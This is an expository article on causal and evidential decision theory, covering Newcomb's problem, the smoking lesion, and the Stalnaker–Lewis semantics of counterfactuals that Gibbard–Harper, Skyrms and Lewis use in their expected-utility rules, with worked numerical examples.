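# Counterfactual and causal decision theory

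## Acts, outcomes and expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will bring. The standard answer is that she should rate each option by the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely they are, and take the option with the highest rating. Since about 1970 philosophers have argued about how to understand one part of that average, the probability that a result comes about *if* she takes the option. Counterfactual and causal decision theories interpret it as the probability that the result would come about if she were to take the option. Their main rival, evidential decision theory, interprets it as how strongly she should expect the result on learning that she had taken the option. Both readings lead to the same act in most everyday choices, and the literature grew out of a handful of strange cases in which they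 lead to different acts.

### The vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the basic terms with a walker who is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The things she can do are the *acts*. The *states* are features of the world outside her control that bear on how an act turns out, here rain or no rain. An act and a state together fix an *outcome*, something she cares about for its own sake, such as getting wet. Her *credence* in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, between 0 and 1, and her *utility* for an outcome is a number for how much she values it. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.6 and her utilities are these:

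| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 5 (dry, encumbered) |
| Leave umbrella | 0 (wet) | 10 (dry, free) |

Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives her 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. These averages are the *expected utilities* of the two acts, so she should take the umbrella.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. If the utilities were 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes would be ranked as before, but leaving the umbrella would now score 4.4 against 4 for taking it, and the recommendation would reverse. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the gaps with lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with a traveller who likes Cardiff best,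 then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam are adjusted until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that takes a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The zero point and unit of the scale can be chosen freely.

An outcome like "wet" leaves out nearly everything about how things went, and some of what it leaves out may matter to the walker (she may mind more if she is on her way to a wedding). Philosophers therefore often work with *histories*, also called possible worlds: complete ways things could go, past and future included. A proposition then corresponds to the set of histories in which it is true, and acts, states and outcomes are all propositions in this sense. In these terms the value of an act $A$ is

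$$V(A)=\sum_{h} P_A(h)\,U(h),$$

where $U(h)$ is the utility of history $h$ and $P_A(h)$ is the probability of $h$ on the supposition that the agent performs $A$. If she cares only about a few features of a history, the histories that share those features all have the same utility, and the sum shrinks to a short one over outcomes like the walker's.

The theories disagree almost entirely about the subscript, that is, about what it is to suppose that the agent performs $A$. They can agree on her credences and utilities. *Decision and foreknowledge*, which treats causal decision theory this way, uses notation that separates these elements. One list gives the agent's credence in each world, and another gives the desirability of each world. For each act, a table between the two lists relates the worlds that might be actual to the worlds that would be actual if she performed the act.

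### Why the probability must depend on the act

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. So he had better not study. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, and Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, supplies utilities for it:

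| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 18 | −5 |
| Does not study | 20 | −3 |

The student relies on the *dominance principle*, under which one act is preferable to another if it has a better outcome in every state. Not studying is better by 2 in both columns, so it dominates. But the argument fails because studying affects which column he ends up in.

The reasoning goes wrong by using the same probability of passing for both acts. Let $p$ be his probability of passing if he studies and $q$ his probability of passing if he does not. Studying is then worth $18p-5(1-p)=23p-5$, and not studying is worth $23q-3$. If $p=q$, studying is worth 2 units less, however likely he is to pass. If $p$ and $q$ can differ, studying is the better act whenever it raises the probability of passing by more than 2/23, or about nine percentage points.

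Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, still the best-known account of choice under uncertainty in economics, gives each state the same probability whichever act is chosen, so dominance follows automatically. Savage knew this limitation and required the problem to be described with states that are independent of the acts, which is usually possible. For the student, the states could be that he would pass only if he studied, that he would pass anyway, or that he would fail anyway. In the first state he gets 18 by studying and −3 by not studying, so dominance no longer applies. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this creates a problem for Savage in particular. He wanted to infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences, but he needs to know some of her beliefs (which states she takes to be independent of her acts) before he can set up the table.

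### The evidential rule

Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, lets the agent describe her problem however she sees it. It fills in the subscript with ordinary *conditional probability*, which for any proposition $X$ is

$$P(X\mid A)=\frac{P(X\;\&\;A)}{P(A)},\qquad P(A)>0.$$

In terms of histories, the agent discards every history in which she does not perform $A$ and scales up the credences of the rest proportionally so that they sum to 1. Suppose the student begins with credence 0.45 that he studies and passes, 0.05 that he studies and fails, 0.2 that he passes without studying and 0.3 that he fails without studying. His probability of passing is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 conditional on studying and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 conditional on not studying. With Titelbaum's utilities, studying has an expected utility of 15.7 and not studying 6.2.

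Put into the general formula, this gives the evidential rule:

$$V_{\text{evid}}(A)=\sum_{h} P(h\mid A)\,U(h).$$

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that scores highest by this rule.

Jeffrey gives a grimmer example of misplaced dominance reasoning. A nation is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, and its rival will follow its lead. War is worse with the weapons than without them (−100 against −50), and so is peace (0 against 50), so disarming dominates. But a believer in deterrence might put the probability of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms. In Titelbaum's calculation, arming then scores −10 and disarming −30. One may well think the believer's credences are wrong, but the way to answer him is to dispute those credences, since the fact that disarming is better in both war and peace doesn't rebut his argument.

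Jeffrey's rule applies to any proposition, whether or not the agent can control it. A fan can use it to work out how glad she would be to hear that an injured player is in tonight's team, which is why people describe it as measuring "news value". An agent who applies it to her own acts treats them the same way, as possible news. The rule also requires her to have a credence in each act she is considering, because $P(A)$ is the denominator. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both objected that someone who is freely deciding whether to do $A$ should not assign a probability to doing it. If they are right, Jeffrey's ratio is undefined for the acts she is choosing between.

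### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which dominance conflicts with Jeffrey's version of expected utility, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box. He left it empty if he predicted that she would take both, or that she would let a coin toss or something similar decide. She knows all of this when she chooses.

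| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, meaning that whichever choice she makes, her credence that he foresaw it, conditional on her making it, is 0.99. Suppose too that her utility goes up in step with the money. By the evidential rule:

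$$V_{\text{evid}}(\text{one box})=0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 0=990{,}000$$

$$V_{\text{evid}}(\text{both boxes})=0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000=11{,}000$$

One-boxing wins by a factor of ninety. By dominance she should take both, since in each column that leaves her exactly $1,000 better off.

One-boxing has the higher score even with a much less accurate predictor, provided his accuracy exceeds 0.5005. Many readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem worked out this threshold themselves. Accuracy here must mean the probability of the prediction given the choice, because that is what the evidential rule uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the reverse, giving its predictor a 90 per cent probability that the agent one-boxes, given that he predicted it, and likewise for two-boxing. If a predictor met that condition but predicted one-boxing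 only one time in a hundred, he would be wrong about most one-boxers, and only about 8 per cent of one-boxers would find the million.

Nozick went through the readers' letters in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 magazine column. Of the first 148, 89 favored taking one box, 37 favored taking both, and the rest proposed to cheat or rejected the set-up. Many of the one-boxers argued that dominance does not apply here because the states depend on the acts, as they do for the student. They could also point out that neither act dominates if the states are instead "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly". Two-boxing then yields $1,000 to one-boxing's $1,000,000 if he is correct, and $1,001,000 to one-boxing's nothing if he is incorrect. These states are also independent of her choice, since their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 whatever she does. So perhaps one should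 use dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise use the probabilities of the states conditional on the acts.

Nozick had formulated that policy himself in 1969, and then rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and anyone whose father is S will die of it too. The gene for the disease also makes people tend towards scholarly behaviour. The man would somewhat prefer to be an academic than a professional baseball player, whether or not he falls ill. But becoming an academic would be evidence that S is his father, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career cannot change who his father is, even though the probability that his father is S depends strongly on that choice.

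### The smoking lesion

Later writers mostly use a case with the same structure, the *smoking lesion*. LessWrong's *Smoking lesion* describes a world in which smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers are no more prone to cancer than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. The agent prefers smoking to not smoking, whether or not she will get cancer. The question is whether she should smoke.

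Smoking dominates abstaining, but it is also evidence of the lesion and therefore of cancer. If the correlation is strong enough, an agent who simply applies the evidential rule will abstain, while an agent who considers only what her smoking can cause will smoke. The Alignment Forum's *smoking lesion* fairly criticizes the story as needlessly confusing because it reverses the real facts about tobacco. Smoking is harmless in the example, and a reader who forgets this will find abstaining sensible for reasons unrelated to the puzzle.

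### Reading "if" counterfactually

If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no influence on the second. Conditional probability reflects such evidence whether or not there is any influence behind it. This is harmless in the student's case, where studying is evidence of passing only because it helps the student pass. In the smoking lesion case, the act is evidence of the outcome because both have a common cause that the agent cannot affect. Nozick concluded that dominance fails only when the acts influence the states, not when they merely change the agent's estimate of which state obtains. This conclusion does not settle how the expected utility formula should include influence.

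Robert Stalnaker had by then developed a theory of *counterfactuals*, conditionals such as "if she took one box, it would be empty". In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, he suggested using them to calculate expected utility. To rate an act, the agent should weight each result by her credence that it would come about if she performed the act, instead of by its probability conditional on her performing it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already made his forecast, and nothing she does now will alter it. Her credence that the million would be in the box if she took one box, or if she took both, is therefore just her credence that it is there. Two-boxing then has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, so expected utility and dominance again favor the same act.

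Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal and published it in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they kept both quantities, calling an act's worth as news its "value" and its effectiveness in getting the agent what she wants its "utility", and argued that a rational agent should maximise utility. Theories that, like theirs, rate options only by what the choice can influence, with everything else held fixed, are called *causal decision theory* (CDT). In Gibbard and Harper's version, the agent must know which counterfactuals to believe before she can apply the theory.

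## Which alternative history a counterfactual describes

Gibbard and Harper's agent has to judge what would happen if she took each of her options, though she will take only one. Nelson Goodman showed in 1947 how hard it is to explain what makes such judgments true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a version of his example, in which someone holds a match that he never strikes. It seems true that if he had struck it, it would have lit. But a struck match lights only if it is dry and there is oxygen in the room, so anyone who makes this judgment must be holding those facts fixed. They can't hold every fact fixed, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman noted that if we say they keep the facts that would still have obtained had the match been struck, we explain one counterfactual by means of others.

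### The nearest history

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, started from how people decide whether to believe a conditional. Extending a suggestion of Ramsey's, he proposed that they add the "if" clause to their beliefs, make whatever changes consistency requires, and check whether the "then" clause is true according to the resulting beliefs. To say what makes a conditional true, he replaced this set of beliefs with a possible history of the world, complete in every detail. "If $A$ were so, $C$ would be so" is true, on his account, when $C$ holds in the history where $A$ holds and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual history.

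More exactly, Stalnaker uses a *selection function* $f$, which takes a proposition $A$ and a history $h$ and returns one history $f(A,h)$. The counterfactual is true in $h$ if $C$ is true in $f(A,h)$. He requires that $A$ hold in the selected history. If $A$ already holds in $h$, the function must select $h$ itself, so a counterfactual about the option an agent really takes concerns the actual history. The selections must also fit together into a single ranking by nearness. (For an impossible $A$ he adds an "absurd world" in which everything is true.)

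This explains why adding a condition can overturn a counterfactual. If this match were struck, it would light, but it doesn't follow that it would light if it were struck after soaking in water overnight. In the nearest history where the match is struck, it is dry, and the histories where it has been soaked are further away.

Stalnaker gives the example of wondering what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. Suppose an employee who didn't ask claims that her boss would have refused. The relevant history matches the actual one up to yesterday, and her boss has the same habits, but she asks for the raise. Her claim is true if he refuses her in that history. She can't observe it, but she can find evidence about it, for instance by asking the boss's secretary what mood he was in.

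She could have asked for the raise at ten or at three, though, and perhaps neither would have been a smaller departure from what actually happened. Suppose a bad lunch spoiled the boss's temper, so that he agrees in the ten o'clock histories and refuses in the three o'clock ones. Stalnaker's rule still requires one nearest history, while Lewis's 1973 theory permits ties. In Lewis's theory, the counterfactual is true if some history with both $A$ and $C$ is nearer to the actual one than any history with $A$ but without $C$. (It is also trivially true if $A$ is impossible.) So "he would have refused" is true if the boss refuses in all the histories tied for nearest. If he refuses in only some of them, both "he would have refused" and "he would have agreed" are false.

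Lewis worded his condition so that it works even when no history is nearest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* reports his example of a printed line one inch long. Among histories in which the line is longer than an inch, those with shorter lines seem nearer, and since the line could always be slightly shorter and still exceed an inch, none of them is nearest. On Lewis's condition, it is still true that if the line were longer than an inch, it would be shorter than two inches, because a history with a 1½-inch line is nearer than any history with a line of two inches or more.

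The example also creates a difficulty for Lewis. By the same reasoning, if the line were longer than an inch, it would be less than 1½ inches long, and less than 1⅓, and less than 1¼, and so on. Together, these seem to imply that if it were longer than an inch, it would not be longer than an inch. John Pollock and Hans Herzberger used arguments of this kind to defend the assumption that there is always a nearest history. Stalnaker replied that in most contexts such tiny differences in length don't affect nearness. That seems right for ordinary conversation, and the example of the employee's boss is a stronger reason to prefer Lewis's version than the line is.

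### Context and backtracking

So far "near" has not been defined. W. V. Quine observed that one can say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults. A speaker interested in Caesar's ruthlessness keeps his character and gives him modern weapons, while one interested in his military methods keeps the weapons he knew. Either statement can be right, but it would be odd to make both together. Stalnaker compares "if" with words like "everyone", whose meaning is constant while the group they cover changes with the conversation. "If" likewise has one meaning, and context supplies the selection function.

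One such shift matters especially for decision theory. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrows an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would be his usual generous self and help. Both arguments are persuasive, but their conclusions conflict.

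The second is a *backtracking* argument. It changes the earlier causes of the supposed event as well as its effects. Lewis thinks the argument is correct in a context that invites it, and that listeners charitably adopt such a context when they hear it. But people soon return to what he calls the standard resolution of the vagueness in counterfactuals. On that reading the past stays as it was, and if Jim asked for help he would somehow have overcome his pride despite the quarrel. English partly marks the backtracking reading, since "there would have to have been no quarrel" is more natural there than "there would have been no quarrel".

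### Lewis's ordering of similarity

The standard reading suggests keeping the actual past until shortly before the supposed event, making the smallest change that brings the event about, and letting things develop from there by the actual laws of nature. This requires a short transition period. For example, if a match was a foot from the box and someone had struck it a moment later, the match would have taken some time to reach the box.

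Lewis agreed that the recipe gives the right answers in ordinary cases, but he didn't want it as his theory because it can't handle suppositions that concern no particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails". It also makes the past independent of the present by definition, so time travel can't even be discussed. He hoped to get the same answers from a general notion of similarity between histories.

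Kit Fine objected to that project. Suppose Richard Nixon never pressed the nuclear button and no nuclear war ever happens. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a history in which he presses it and a small fault stops the signal is much more like ours than one in which nuclear war destroys civilisation. If nearness means similarity, the counterfactual appears to be false.

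Lewis replied by asking what kind of similarity would make the counterfactual true. He assumed that the button works perfectly and that the laws are deterministic, meaning that the laws and the complete state of the world at one time determine everything at every other time. He compared four histories in which Nixon presses the button. A "miracle" is an event that breaks the laws of the actual history.

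| History | What happens | Match with the actual history | Miracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses, and the missiles launch | Perfect until just before he presses | One small |
| Lawful | He presses without any breach of law | Not perfect at any time | None |
| Fizzle | As in War, but the signal vanishes in the wire | Perfect until just before, then only approximate | Two small |
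| Cover-up | As in Fizzle, but every trace of the act vanishes too | Perfect except for a short interval | One small, one vast |

Fine's counterfactual is true only if War is the nearest history to the actual one. War is nearer than Lawful only if a long stretch of perfect match with actual history outweighs a small miracle. If two histories obey the same deterministic laws and match exactly at any time, they match at all times. Since Lawful obeys the actual laws but differs from actual history at some time, it differs at every time, even in the remote past.

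Fizzle resembles actual history more than War does, but the match is only approximate, because Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and light carrying the image of his finger is travelling into space. Lewis therefore needs an approximate match to matter less than avoiding even one extra small miracle. In Cover-up, the match becomes perfect again and stays perfect forever. This requires different violations of law in different places to correct the fingerprints, memories, sound recordings and light waves. Together they make a large miracle, and Lewis needs avoiding it to matter more than the perfect match it produces.

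He arrived at this order of priorities:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity of particular facts, even in matters people care about greatly.

None of these priorities is defined in terms of the direction of time. Lewis thinks the past stays fixed because a small miracle can make a history diverge from ours, but only an enormous one can make it converge again after the change has left many traces. He concedes that the difference between past and future would disappear in a universe containing a single atom.

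The reply answers Fine's objection, but few people would say that the history with the nuclear war is more similar to the actual one than the history with the faulty wire. Lewis acknowledged that he chose the similarity relation to fit the counterfactuals he already took to be true. That is a reasonable way to build a theory of meaning, but it makes the similarity ordering weak evidence when people disagree about the counterfactual itself.

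The last priority, approximate similarity, is the least secure. In a case due to Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline a bet on heads, and the coin, which falls purely by chance, lands heads. "If you had bet, you would have won" sounds plainly true. But among the histories in which you bet, the coin lands heads in some and tails in others. The toss breaks no law in any of them, and they all match the actual history perfectly up to the bet. The heads histories are closer to the actual one only in approximate similarity, which Lewis's ordering may give no weight. If it gives none, the heads and tails histories tie, and you can't say that you would have won. Lewis mentioned the case and admitted that he did not know why it seems to require some weight for approximate similarity when other cases seem to require none.

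One repair is to hold fixed how the coin lands because your bet has no influence on it. This gives the right answer, and it would let the result vary if betting meant that you tossed the coin yourself. But Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he could not easily adopt an account of counterfactuals that relies on causation.

### The two readings in Newcomb's problem

Suppose an agent has taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem and found the opaque one empty. One friend tells her, "If you had taken only the opaque box, it would have been full," reasoning that the predictor is hardly ever wrong, so he would have foreseen that choice and put the million in. Another friend tells her, "If you had taken only the opaque box, it would still have been empty," reasoning that the predictor had already left it empty before she chose.

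Both remarks can sound true, for the same reason as with Jim and Jack. The friend who thinks the box would have been full backtracks from the agent's choice to an earlier state of mind that the predictor would have detected, then reasons forward to the money. His remark describes a history in which the predictor is right. The other friend keeps the past as it was, so his remark describes a history in which the agent changes her mind at the last moment and the predictor makes one of his rare mistakes. Lewis's ordering favors this second history, which matches the actual one perfectly until shortly before she chooses.

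A decision theory must specify which reading it uses, because the two lead to different choices. With a predictor who never errs, the backtracking reading makes one-boxing worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. If the past stays fixed, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, as it did on Stalnaker's proposal. Telling an agent to consider what would happen if she took one box doesn't specify a reading, since she can interpret that instruction either way.

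Causal decision theorists have dealt with this in different ways. According to Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis used English counterfactuals on their standard reading. Brian Skyrms distrusted their ambiguity and stipulated that everything stays fixed except the choice and whatever it causally influences. The contents of the box and the outcome of Morgenbesser's coin toss therefore stay fixed, and no theory of similarity is needed. Later theorists who derive counterfactuals from causal models make a similar stipulation.

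Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that Gibbard and Harper's theory in fact recommends one-boxing. He thinks a reliable predictor must be right in nearly all the histories near the actual one. Otherwise the agent could hardly be confident that the predictor is right in the actual history, since for all she knows it is one of the histories where he is wrong. If the predictor is right in all the nearby histories, then in the nearest history where she takes one box, he foresaw it and the box is full.

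The argument assumes that the histories the agent thinks might be actual are largely the same as those near the actual one. Dorst acknowledges this assumption and thinks it harmless, but it fails on Lewis's ordering. If the agent is going to take both boxes, a history in which she wavers at the last second and takes only the empty one is very near, because its past is almost exactly the same. Yet she can be nearly certain that no such history is actual. Dorst's conclusion requires an ordering on which preserving the predictor's accuracy matters more than matching the past, and a two-boxer has no reason to accept that ordering.

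His other criticism is more successful. Gibbard and Harper call a state causally independent of a choice between two acts when it would hold if the agent did one act if and only if it would hold if she did the other. Suppose a man can visit the zoo today or never. If he went, it would have been true a year ago that he was one year away from going to the zoo, and if he stayed at home, it would not have been. By Gibbard and Harper's definition, a fact about last year then causally depends on what he does today, which is absurd, so the definition is too crude. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to the money. Lewis limited his claim that the past stays fixed to propositions entirely about the earlier time. The proposition that a box contains a million dollars at noon is entirely about noon, whereas the proposition that the man was a year away from a zoo visit is partly about what happens today.

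### The coin that nobody tossed

Fixing the past still leaves some counterfactuals unsettled, such as whether a fair coin that is never tossed would have landed heads if someone had tossed it. *Conditional excluded middle* is the principle that either $C$ would be so if $A$ were so, or $C$ would not be so if $A$ were so. It implies that the coin either would have landed heads if tossed or would not have. Yet nothing about the coin, the laws of nature or the past seems to favor one result over the other.

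Stalnaker accepts the principle, which follows from his rule. If there is a single nearest history in which someone tosses the coin, it lands heads in that history or it doesn't. Lewis rejects the principle because he holds that the nearest heads and tails histories are equally near. On his view, "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, though it would have landed one way or the other. He made the same point with Quine's example of the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. It doesn't seem true that if they had been compatriots, both would have been French, or that both would have been Italian.

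Lewis's further reason concerns the word "might". If someone had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, and it might have landed tails. Lewis took "it might have landed heads" to mean that it is not the case that it would have failed to land heads. Given conditional excluded middle, it follows that it *would* have landed heads. The same steps show that it would have landed tails. "Might" and "would" are then equivalent for any possible supposition, which can't be right.

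Stalnaker's evidence comes from how people disagree with counterfactuals. To contradict "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess", people say that if Kennedy were alive, we *would* be in it. They don't seem to distinguish denying the whole conditional from denying its second half. On Lewis's theory they should, since the conditional can be false merely because of a tie. James Higginbotham later found the same pattern with "no one" and "everyone". "No one would decline if they were invited" seems equivalent to "everyone would not decline if they were invited".

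Stalnaker treats nearness as vague, so ties don't force him to claim that there is a hidden fact about the coin. On one way of making nearness precise, the coin would have landed heads, and on another it would have landed tails. The "either ... or" statement is true on all of them, so it is true outright even though neither half is. He takes "it might have landed heads" to mean roughly that, for all we know, it would have landed heads. This can hold even if it is true that the coin would have landed tails, so "might" is no longer equivalent to "would".

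Another argument appeals to probability. Most people would say there is a 50 per cent chance that the coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, and the same chance that it would have landed tails. The two conditionals can't both be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is the sum, 100 per cent. On Lewis's view both are false, and anyone who realised this should give each a probability of zero. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking about Worlds*, argues that such judgments support conditional excluded middle and count against Lewis's account of "might".

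A follower of Lewis can answer that people are really reporting a different counterfactual: if someone had tossed the coin, its *chance* of landing heads would have been 50 per cent. Lewis accepted counterfactuals about chances. But people were not asked about that counterfactual, and Stalnaker can take their answers literally, so he has the stronger argument on this point. In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz say the principle has recently become popular because of the linguistic evidence, which they reexamine.

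Even so, Stalnaker's defence of conditional excluded middle does not guarantee that each of an agent's options would have one definite result. As Gallow points out, it can be true that either the coin would land heads if tossed or it would not, without either conditional being true.

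## Expected utility computed from counterfactuals

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, adopted Stalnaker's proposal to use credences in counterfactuals as the weights in an expected utility. With $A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O$ standing for "if the agent did $A$, outcome $O$ would come about", their rule is

$$V_{\text{count}}(A)=\sum_{O} P(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O)\,U(O).$$

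The only change from the evidential rule is that $P(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} O)$ replaces $P(O\mid A)$.

In Newcomb's problem, let $p$ be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Since her choice can't affect what is there, $p$ is also her credence that the million would be there whichever choice she made. The two scores are then

$$V_{\text{count}}(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

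$$V_{\text{count}}(\text{both boxes})=1{,}001{,}000\,p+1{,}000\,(1-p)=1{,}000{,}000\,p+1{,}000.$$

Two-boxing scores $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of $p$. $p$ depends on what she expects herself to do, so the description of the problem doesn't fix it. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate and she thinks she is equally likely to choose either way, $p$ is 0.5, and the scores are 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. If she is nearly sure that she will take both boxes, $p$ is close to 0.01 and the scores are about 10,000 and 11,000. She may therefore come to expect very little money as she makes up her mind.

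All this assumes the standard reading of "if", with the past held fixed. *An argument against some causal decision theories* describes someone who would like to go for a walk, but only if it isn't raining, and it is raining heavily. Since she goes out only in dry weather, "if she went for a walk, it would be dry" is true on a backtracking reading. If she used that conditional in the formula, the formula would recommend going for a walk despite the rain.

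### A bet with no definite result

The rule also needs what Gallow calls *counterfactual determinacy*. In every history the agent thinks possible, each of her options must have one particular outcome that would come about if she took it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper assumed something of this kind to illustrate the main ideas. The assumption is doubtful for coin tosses.

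Gallow's example is a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You lose $99 on heads and $100 on tails, so you should decline. But suppose nothing settles how the coin would land. Then "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" are both false in every history. Your credence in each is zero, so the value of taking the bet is 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0. Declining is also worth 0, so the rule permits you to take the bet.

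If declining costs a cent, it scores −0.01 while betting still scores 0, so the rule requires you to bet. The problem is that the weights for betting add up to 0 instead of 1. As a result, adding a constant to every utility can change the ranking of acts, whereas proper weights would add the same constant to every act's score. For example, if you start with $1,000 and measure utility by your final wealth, declining scores about 1,000 and betting still scores 0, so the rule happens to give the right advice. What you should do can't depend on where you set the zero of the utility scale, because that choice is arbitrary.

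Conditional excluded middle does not rescue the rule on Stalnaker's reading, because the formula uses your credences in the two separate conditionals, and he denies that either is true. If you think there is always a fact about how the coin would have landed, you can keep the rule unchanged. Your credence in each conditional will then be 0.5, and the bet will be worth −$99.50. Brian Hedden, a recent defender of the rule, is attracted to this view. Most founders of causal decision theory looked for a formula that gives −$99.50 without assuming this.

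### Factors outside the agent's influence

Skyrms avoided counterfactuals in his formula altogether. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, reaches Skyrms's rule by changing one term of the evidential rule. Suppose the agent divides the possibilities into states $K_1, K_2, \dots$, exactly one of which obtains, and lists the possible consequences $C_1, C_2, \dots$ of her act. She can then organise the evidential calculation in two stages:

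$$V_{\text{evid}}(A)=\sum_j P(K_j\mid A)\sum_i P(C_i\mid A\,\&\,K_j)\,U(A\,\&\,C_i\,\&\,K_j).$$

The inner sum is the value of the act if $K_j$ obtains, and the outer sum averages these values. The act can be a mere symptom of a state, and it affects the outer weights $P(K_j\mid A)$ even then. Skyrms replaces those weights with her plain credences in the states:

$$V_{\text{Skyrms}}(A)=\sum_j P(K_j)\sum_i P(C_i\mid A\,\&\,K_j)\,U(A\,\&\,C_i\,\&\,K_j).$$

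The replacement is legitimate only if each $K_j$ fully specifies the factors that affect the outcomes of her acts and that she cannot influence. Anything she can influence belongs among the consequences, where its probability still depends on the act.

Armendt works through a version of the smoking lesion, with a gene in place of the lesion. Enjoying a cigarette is worth 2 units and cancer −1,000. The probability of enjoyment is 0.95 if the agent smokes and 0.05 if she refrains. The probability of cancer is 0.845 with the gene and 0.155 without it, whether or not she smokes. The inner sums are then:

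| | Smokes | Refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | −843.1 | −844.9 |
| Does not have the gene | −153.1 | −154.9 |

Smoking is 1.8 units better in both rows, so by Skyrms's rule it is 1.8 units better overall, however likely she thinks it is that she has the gene. The evidential rule weights the same four numbers by her credences conditional on each act. In Armendt's example, her credence in the gene is about 0.85 conditional on smoking and 0.15 conditional on refraining, which makes smoking worth about −738 and refraining about −260.

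An agent may doubt the causal hypothesis she is relying on. Armendt advises including the rival hypotheses in the partition, since she cannot influence which one is true either. Suppose she has 2 per cent credence that smoking does cause cancer and raises her risk by 15 percentage points. That possibility lowers her expected utility by 0.02 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 3 units, which is more than the 1.8 she gains by smoking, so she should refrain. Under Skyrms's rule, then, believing that the correlation is probably spurious is not enough to justify smoking.

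The $100 bet is easy to evaluate this way, without determining how the coin *would* land. If you know that the coin is fair, that fact is part of every $K_j$. The probability of heads, given the bet and the coin's fairness, is 0.5, so the bet is worth −$99.50.

### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis published his own version in 1981. He called the states in his partition *dependency hypotheses* and defined them as maximally specific propositions about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. Exactly one of them holds in any history, and which one holds does not depend on what she does now. His rule is

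$$V_{\text{Lewis}}(A)=\sum_{K} P(K)\,V_{\text{evid}}(A\,\&\,K).$$

The last term is the evidential value of doing $A$ in a world where $K$ holds. Using evidential value causes no problem there, because $K$ already fully specifies how the things she cares about depend on her act, so doing $A$ can't give her any more evidence about that dependence.

The states that Savage needed for the student deciding whether to study are dependency hypotheses. Suppose the student has credence 0.5 that he would pass only if he studied, 0.4 that he would pass either way and 0.1 that he would fail either way. With Titelbaum's utilities, studying is worth 0.5 × 18 + 0.4 × 18 + 0.1 × (−5) = 15.7. Not studying is worth 0.5 × (−3) + 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × (−3) = 6.2. The evidential rule gave the same figures because his decision to study is not evidence about which hypothesis is true.

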